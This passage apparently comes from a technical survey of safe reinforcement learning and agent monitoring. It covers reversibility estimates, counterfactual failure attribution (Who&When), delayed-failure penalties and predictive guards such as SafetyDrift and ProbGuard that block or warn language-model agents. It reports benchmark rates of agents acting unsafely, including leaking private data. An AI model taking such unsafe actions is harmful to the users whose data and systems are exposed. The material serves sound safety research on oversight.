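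Computing the degree directly would require searching for a way back, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network on an easier task. It receives two observations from the same run and predicts which came first. On the island with water, an agent that wanders back and forth visits neighbouring cells in either order, so the predicted probability stays near one half. But the junction always comes before the first track cell, and the network can learn this without rewards or failure labels, from runs that stop after a few track cells. It can therefore mark the entry to the track before the agent has ever failed.

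The theory behind this compares the state before an action with the state after it. It uses the probability that, in a run containing both states, a visit to the earlier one comes after a visit to the later one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this probability is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the earlier state under its current policy. If the first probability is estimated at 0.01, the agent returns at most 2% of the time.

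A low reversibility estimate may reflect the agent's habits instead of the environment, since every step looks irreversible if the agent never turns back. The method therefore relies on a policy that changes during training and keeps some randomness. If the policy gives every action a probability of at least ρ, an action that the agent can undo in K steps gets an estimate of at least ρ^K/2. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, that takes at least 17 moves to undo. With ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum for K = 17 is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too small to distinguish that push from a permanent one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method compares only observations within a fixed time window, so it can miss longer ways back.

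The reversibility estimates worked well in several small environments. In Turf, stepping on grass spoils it permanently. After learning reversibility from a random policy's runs, an agent that rejected actions with an estimate below 0.2 learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly. In CartPole, adding such a filter to a random policy kept the pole balanced, seemingly indefinitely, even though the filter had learned from random runs that lasted only 20 steps on average.

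The main objection to filtering out irreversible acts is that many of them are harmless. An agent can't undo the delivery of a parcel, and the right move on the ledge is irreversible because it makes the agent permanently safe. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible act can permanently remove a risk. If the agent can't drive back along the main road, staying on it looks as irreversible as entering the track, and a filter that rejects both leaves the agent with no available action.

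An irreversibility flag is therefore a better reason to investigate an action than to forbid it. The flag can narrow a long run down to a few decisions, and the counterfactual test can then separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier to check whether the agent's current state is already irreversible. On the track, that check would detect the irreversible state only after the turn, so it would help only if a person could lift the agent out.

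### Searching a long run for the steps that mattered

A policy trained in a simulator may do worse in the real environment because the simulator was inaccurate. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the time steps where such errors caused the drop in performance. They replay a real run but substitute the simulator's output at a chosen group of steps. The policy continues from there, with the run's other random events held fixed. The change in the final score is the effect of that group, and Shapley values divide the total effect among the steps.

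A run of T steps has 2^T possible groups of steps, far too many to test. Li and colleagues assume that only a small number of steps, K, matter. Their program divides the run into two blocks, measures each block's credit, discards any block with almost none, and halves the rest, repeating until it reaches single steps. The number of simulated runs grows roughly as 2^K · log T, so it rises slowly with the length of the run but quickly with the number of causes.

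In the tests, an ordinary simulator stood in for the learned one, and a deliberately disturbed copy for reality. In one test on Pong, the disturbance blacked out the screen at random steps, and the agent's score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. One came at step 536, but the score didn't drop until about step 600. On runs of 1,000 steps, the block-by-block search found the cause with 148 simulated runs, while the same calculation without that search didn't find it with 5,000.

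The Pong result is good evidence that the method can trace a loss to a cause dozens of steps earlier. The longest test, with runs of up to a million steps, is weaker evidence of this because it had no delay between cause and loss. Each planted error subtracted a fixed penalty at the step where it occurred.

Changing steps in groups also lets the search handle cases like the rover, where two errors are each enough for failure. But the search can miss errors that cancel out. If one error lowers the score by one point and another in the same block raises it by one, the block's credit is 0 and the program discards both. Li and colleagues assume that the important errors all push the score in the same direction. They consider this realistic because simulator errors usually hurt a policy that was optimised for the simulator.

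### Reading the logs of language-model agents

Systems built from language models leave logs in plain text, so another approach is to read the log and judge where the run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The dataset, Who&When, tests whether a language model can find the same step.

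The researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained it. The table gives the percentage of logs in which GPT-4o picked exactly the right step, averaged over tests where it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Systems built by an algorithm | Hand-built system |
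|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Reading the log one step at a time was the best method for finding the exact step, but its overall average of 14.2% was only slightly better than the 11.6% for random guessing. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, and the best method for that was right 53.5% of the time. On the hand-built system's longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods found the exact step close to 0% of the time. Some of that decline is expected because a longer log has more steps to choose from. An approximate answer may be enough for an engineer, and reading the whole log at once came within five steps on 43% of the hand-built system's logs.

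Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the log by tracing dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on the algorithm-built systems and 29.1% on the hand-built one. Its results also suggest that a stronger language model isn't enough without a structured search. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scored steps with a lightweight method that generates no text. It found the step more accurately than the language-model methods in the comparison and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

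In October 2026, *ReCast* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) each reported the best step-level accuracy on Who&When among the methods they compared. Scores vary widely between benchmarks. *ReCast* reports 84.1% on AFTraj-2K but 35.7% and 27.0% on the two parts of TraceElephant. On the part where it scored 35.7%, the right step was among its top five candidates 78% of the time, which would give an engineer a useful shortlist.

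It is less clear why language models do so poorly when simply asked which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether they lack the ability or already encode the answer but don't express it.

The labels are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction turns failure into success, once the later actions are also corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this definition can pick out a harmless mistake. Suppose an agent misspells a word at step 3 and enters the track at step 50. Correcting the spelling and everything after it produces a success, so step 3 counts as the decisive error. But a run that keeps the misspelling and gets everything else right also succeeds, so the misspelling made no difference. *Neglected Free Lunch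 from Post-training* (2026) defines the target as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which rules out the misspelling.

The experts who labelled Who&When looked for the most serious mistake, so they would probably have ignored the spelling. But they judged this by reading logs. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. A high score on the dataset shows that a method agrees with the experts. Rerunning the systems with the marked step corrected would show how often the experts were right.

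### Credit for decisions during training

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) run the counterfactual test while a language-model agent is learning. The agent answers questions that require several linked passages, such as where the founder of a museum was born. It can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give its final answer. It scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct.

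For each selected decision, the program restores the agent's tools to their state at that point. It then runs the action the agent chose and, separately, an alternative, and the same frozen copy of the policy continues from each to the end. The action's *credit* is the average difference in final score between the two.

An action's credit depends on which alternative the program compares it with. Suppose an agent at the junction scores 1 for staying safe and 0 for failing. If the alternative is a coin flip between entering the track and staying on the road, the average score is 0.5, so entering has a credit of −0.5 and staying has a credit of +0.5. If the alternative is always staying on the road, the credits are −1 and 0. In both cases, the credits differ by 1.

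Meng and colleagues prove that the training signal can point in the wrong direction if the program's choice of alternative depends on the agent's action. For example, if the program always chose an alternative at least as bad as the agent's action, even entering the track would never get negative credit.

Replaying every decision would be expensive. In a run of 100 decisions, two continuations from each would take about 10,000 further steps. Meng and colleagues instead predict the credit of every decision and replay only a random sample. If the prediction is d, the program replays the decision with probability q, and the replay shows a difference D, the corrected credit is

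d + (D − d)/q.

If a decision is not replayed, its estimate is the prediction d. Suppose d is 0.1, q is 0.2 and every replay would show a difference of 1. The estimate is then 4.6 one time in five and 0.1 otherwise, so it averages exactly 1. The average is right even when the prediction is poor, but a single estimate can be far off.

The agents trained on these credits gave correct, fully supported answers to 56.7% of questions in HotpotQA and 36.8% in MuSiQue, two standard question sets. Agents trained with the same amount of replay but without the correction scored 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points lower. Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight random seeds and report that the gain builds up over many updates, while the benefit of any single update is uncertain.

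The episodes have only about a dozen decisions, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a delay of 100 steps. Freezing the policy is also a weakness when either of two mistakes is enough to cause failure. If the rover's policy always skips both fluids, a replay that adds oil fails because the policy then skips the coolant, and a replay that adds coolant fails for lack of oil. Both corrections get a credit of 0, so the training signal doesn't reinforce either one.

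## Looking ahead with a model of the environment

The counterfactual test replays a decision after the fact. An agent can run much the same test before it acts if it has a model of its environment that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. At the junction, it could simulate turning into the track and the 101 steps that follow, and so find the failure without having experienced one. A method that learns only from recorded runs has no evidence that the track leads to failure until some agent has reached the end of it. But the model is usually learned too, and its predictions may become unreliable long before step 101.

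### A penalty that makes up for the delay

Thomas and colleagues assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it arrives within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. For a braking car, H* is the time it takes to stop. On the example track, it is 100. The assumption excludes a world with tracks of every length.

They then work out how heavily a failure has to count. Write −C for the agent's reward at every step after a failure, and let rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max. After a fatal action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps and −C from then on, which has a discounted total of

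[r_max · (1 − γ^H\*) − C · γ^H\*] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action the agent can stay safe forever, and it then collects at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always worth more if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max.

With a penalty this large, the best policy never takes a fatal action. Discounting still reduces the weight of a distant failure, but the penalty is large enough to compensate. The table gives the minimum C for rewards between 0 and 1.

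| Bound H* | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 168 | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 steps | 2 × 10²² | 23,000 | 1.72 |

Raising the bound from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the penalty C by about 16 at γ = 0.99 and by about 250 at γ = 0.95. The agent also incurs C at every step after the failure. At γ = 0.95 and a bound of 100 steps, the total is about −3,360, while the most the agent could earn from the task is 20. A 1% error in a value network's estimate of the total penalty would exceed the whole range of task returns.

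The printed formula is one step short because it starts counting at the fatal action, whereas the assumption requires counting from the state that the action leads to. For the turn at the junction, the exponent should be 101, which raises C at γ = 0.99 from 1.73 to 1.76.

Setting the bound too low does more damage. Suppose the designer assumes 10 steps and sets C to 0.11 at γ = 0.99, and the track gives a reward of 1 per step. Even with perfect predictions, the agent turns onto the track unless the main road gives at least 0.60 per step. A bound that is too high is safer but slows learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised C by hand, the agent had fewer failures and took longer to earn reward.

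### Ten imagined steps

Their algorithm alternates between acting, improving its model and improving its policy. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, then starts from states in the agent's real experience and predicts H steps ahead, using a randomly chosen network at each step. It trains the value function and policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted steps. Ideally H would exceed H*, but nobody knows H* in advance. Thomas and colleagues tried H values of 5 and 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout.

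On the track, an agent that imagines 10 steps ahead from the junction gets only to cell 10, where nothing has gone wrong. Its imagined runs can't reach the failure until it is in cell 91. Even a perfect model therefore couldn't prevent the first crash. After that crash, the agent has real experience of all 100 cells, and bootstrapping can slowly carry the penalty back to the junction.

The experiments used four simulated robots that were standard tests at the time: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A failure was a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. Averaged over five training runs per task, the method's reward was similar to or higher than that of the earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures. Each training run took up to 72 hours on a graphics processor.

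Some of the advantage may come from the rival methods' short horizons. Their safety critics used γ between 0.5 and 0.6 and thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. By the earlier formula for warning distance, an alarm with these settings first sounds one to three steps before a certain failure. None of the settings that Thomas and colleagues tried for the rivals would have given more than four steps of warning. Their own method imagined 10 steps ahead and used γ = 0.99, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a model from the benefit of looking further ahead.

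The idea has since spread to agents that use language models to operate software. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the environment and predict what an action will lead to. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small learned simulator of the kind researchers had developed for games and robots.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

If a model has a 0.99 probability of predicting each simulated step correctly, independently of the other steps, a 10-step forecast is entirely right 90% of the time and a 100-step forecast only 37% of the time. The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. After one mistake, the model may be predicting from a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

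The calculation is also too pessimistic, because a forecast can contain errors and still lead to the right decision. If the model's only mistake is to place the agent one cell too far forward or back on a track with no exits, it still predicts a crash after about 100 steps, and the agent makes the same decision at the junction.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts at 1% of steps that the agent has left the track for good. It then gives the first cell a failure probability of 0.37 instead of 1. If it also wrongly predicts a crash at 1% of steps on the main road, it gives 100 steps of the road a failure probability of 0.63 instead of 0, so the road looks more dangerous than the track. The model ranks the two correctly only if these error rates are below about 0.7%. The ranking therefore depends on how often the model confuses doomed states with safe ones, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

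In Thomas and colleagues' theory, the model predicts a set of possible next states that must include the true one, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. They prove that if any action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's preferred action is safe. In unfamiliar states, though, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches that value, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee safety. Their algorithm averages over its networks because taking the worst case made it too cautious, so the proof doesn't cover the agent they tested.

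The theory also assumes that each action has only one possible result. An appendix sketches an extension to random outcomes that the paper doesn't test, and it doesn't work as written. Its penalty formula requires q · γ^H to exceed p, where p is the failure probability above which an action counts as too risky, and q is the smallest chance that such an action fails within H steps. The appendix states that q can't exceed p, so the condition never holds for γ below 1.

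Suppose one action fails immediately with probability 0.05, and another fails 100 steps later with probability 0.06. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the second probability is discounted to 0.06 × 0.37 = 0.022, so the agent prefers the second action, which is more likely to fail. Raising the failure penalty C doesn't help, because it scales both penalties by the same factor.

### Steps or jumps

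A model can also predict the situation many steps ahead in a single jump. Ten jumps of 10 steps cover the same distance as 100 single steps. If each single step is right with probability 0.99 and each jump with probability 0.95, the whole forecast is right 60% of the time with jumps and 37% with single steps. Jumps do better as long as each one is right more than 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. The network for survival probability in Li and colleagues' Safe-CRL makes jumps of random length, 100 steps on average, and predicts only whether the run has failed by the end of the jump.

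However, a jump model has to assume which actions the agent takes during the jump. If it is learned from one policy's runs, it predicts what happens when the agent keeps following that policy, whereas a single-step model can compare any two sequences of actions. A jump can also miss a failure that happens partway through if the environment keeps running afterward.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using language models as predictors. In "direct" mode, the model predicted whether the agent's action h steps ahead would break a safety rule. In "iterative" mode, it first predicted each step in between. Seven models made forecasts for recorded runs, up to the sixth action in office-style software tasks and the third in simulated household tasks.

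Neither mode was better overall. When Qwen3.5-27B could see all the rules of the software tasks, it was more accurate at the sixth action when it imagined the steps, but it caught fewer of the risky actions. Several models caught clearly fewer risks beyond the first action even though their accuracy barely changed. Most actions in the data are harmless, so a model can have high accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

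Each label in this test applies to only one action. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent publishes private data at the third action and acknowledges the result at the fourth. The correct forecast for the fourth action is "no risk", although the harm is already done. A guard that relied on that forecast alone would let the run go ahead. To catch the harm, it would have to check every step up to the limit, or predict whether anything goes wrong by then.

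### Limited and unlimited look-ahead

A *shield* checks a proposed action and blocks it if the predicted danger is too high. Many shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Probabilistic model checking* removes this limit. It uses a *Markov chain*, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, to calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This probability is F for the behaviour that the chain describes.

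Unlimited look-ahead can work even with a crude chain. Suppose a designer merges all 100 track cells into one state, "on the track". In the recorded runs, 99 of every 100 steps from this state lead back to it and one leads to failure. The chain's probability of failure is then 0.05 within five steps and 0.55 within 80 steps. Both figures are wrong for nearly every cell, but the chain's probability of eventual failure is 1, which is correct for all of them.

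Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use a monitor that looks five steps ahead. They recorded 357 runs of a language-model agent on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how far its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five levels from "safe" to "violated". For instance, reading customer records raises the level, and a later external email may then count as a leak. The monitor takes less than a microsecond to look up the probability of reaching "violated" within five steps.

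They chose a limit because their chain makes eventual violation certain from every state. Violation is certain because the chain has no state for a finished task. Only 4% of the system-administration runs contained a violation, and the rest ended without one, but the chain treats the agent as if it worked forever. Counting an unfinished run as permanently safe is the opposite mistake. With a "finished" state, the probability of violation without a limit would be informative again.

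*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled Pro2Guard) uses unlimited look-ahead. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. A Markov chain over these states is estimated from 30 recorded runs per task, and the model checker PRISM uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

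A calculation takes 430 milliseconds on average for household tasks. With the answers computed in advance, a check takes under 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states. The unlimited calculation is therefore practical for chains this small, and getting enough data is the harder problem. According to Wang and colleagues' own analysis, 30 runs are too few for a guarantee. Estimating the true probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs, even under the weaker of two sets of conditions.

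To avoid treating unseen moves as impossible, they add one imaginary observation of every move that the designer hasn't ruled out. On the track, this could make the estimated risk far too low. Suppose the designer gives each cell its own state and doesn't rule out an escape to safety. After 30 runs, each cell has 30 real moves to the next cell, one imaginary move to the next cell, and one imaginary escape. The chance of getting through all 100 cells without an escape is (31/32)¹⁰⁰, so the chain assigns a probability of 0.04 to a failure that is certain to happen. If the cells are merged into one state, the same correction gives 31/32, or 0.97.

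Without a monitor, a household agent built on GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6% but also cut completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent at the same threshold resulted in 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% completion, which looks like a much better trade-off for most purposes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At the loosest threshold, it raised no alarms on the safe runs and warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest warning concerns a rule that gives the car 10 seconds to stop after a yellow light, so most of that time is the rule's built-in countdown. A 13.41-second warning about a red light is more impressive, because that rule allows only 0.2 seconds. At 10 checks a second,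 that warning came 134 steps ahead. The headline figure of 38.66 seconds comes from a threshold at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

### How much do the forecasts for language-model agents foresee?

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs held out of training. It caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. It warned 3.7 steps ahead on average, and the runs averaged 8.3 steps. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

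These results may reflect the type of task more than the agent's path through it. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling task before the agent acted would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor has access to the task type, so it could match this rule without any foresight. Its advantage over the rule may be that it allows the harmless first steps. Testing it within the data-handling tasks, where violations and safe runs are both common, would be more informative.

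They also use "point of no return" differently from other work on this subject, to mean a state from which the agent, if left alone, has at least an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. This is F with a time limit. Someone could still stop the agent in most of these states, so L may be 0.

Lin and colleagues' guard represents the state as a learned, fixed-size summary that a small network updates after every action. The training labels are 1 for a hazardous action and for the step just before it, 0.51 and 0.26 for the two steps before that, and 0 for anything earlier, so they have the same faults as other fixed windows. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. The researchers trained the guard on SafetyDrift's data and applied it unchanged to three other collections of agent runs.

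| Data | Unsafe runs with no alarm | Safe runs with an alarm | Average steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.63 |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% | 0.33 |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% | 0.27 |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% | 0.61 |

The paper defines the last column as an average over only the runs with an early warning. That can't be right, because every early warning came at least one step ahead and three of the averages are below 1. The averages presumably count the other runs as zeros. If so, the early warnings on ASSE-Security, where 34.8% of unsafe runs got one, came about 1.8 steps ahead on average.

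Some of the drop outside SafetyDrift is expected, because the other three collections consist mainly of immediate hazards. But the guard also receives the task instruction, so on SafetyDrift it too could have learned which tasks tend to go wrong. A test on ASSE-Security gives better evidence that the forecasting part is useful. Removing that part reduced the share of unsafe runs with an early warning from 34.8% to 25.8% and raised false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%.

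Lin and colleagues also ran their guard alongside a live agent on 100 cases. The share of unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 19% to 73%, while the agent's success on harmless cases fell from 94% to 90%. In their tests on SafetyDrift's data, *SafePred* missed 63% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 44% of safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per check, though they were measuring a competitor to their own guard.

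Few disasters involving such agents have been recorded, so Xiong and colleagues train their guard, JANUS, on simulated ones. One program takes actions, another simulates the tools' responses, and a reviewer discards inconsistent or incomplete runs. The guard can therefore learn about failures that have never happened, but only those that the simulator can simulate.

A forecast helps only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues let agents built on four language models consult a predictor when they chose to. The agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of the software tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks. When a guard instead checked every eligible action and could block it, rule-following in the software tasks improved for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but the agents used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes).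 In the household tasks, the share completed safely rose for one model and fell for three.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text, and one agent followed the rules slightly better. They take this as a sign that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. But the predictor's verdicts stayed in place, so the guard could still block the actions it judged risky. When they reversed the verdicts as well, rule-following reached 90 out of 100, but task completion fell to 14, and an agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule.

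In the last variant, the guard tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result. Rule-following was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary predictions, so exact knowledge of the next step brought no improvement. The same check wouldn't help at the junction, because the first track cell isn't a failure and the guard would approve the turn.
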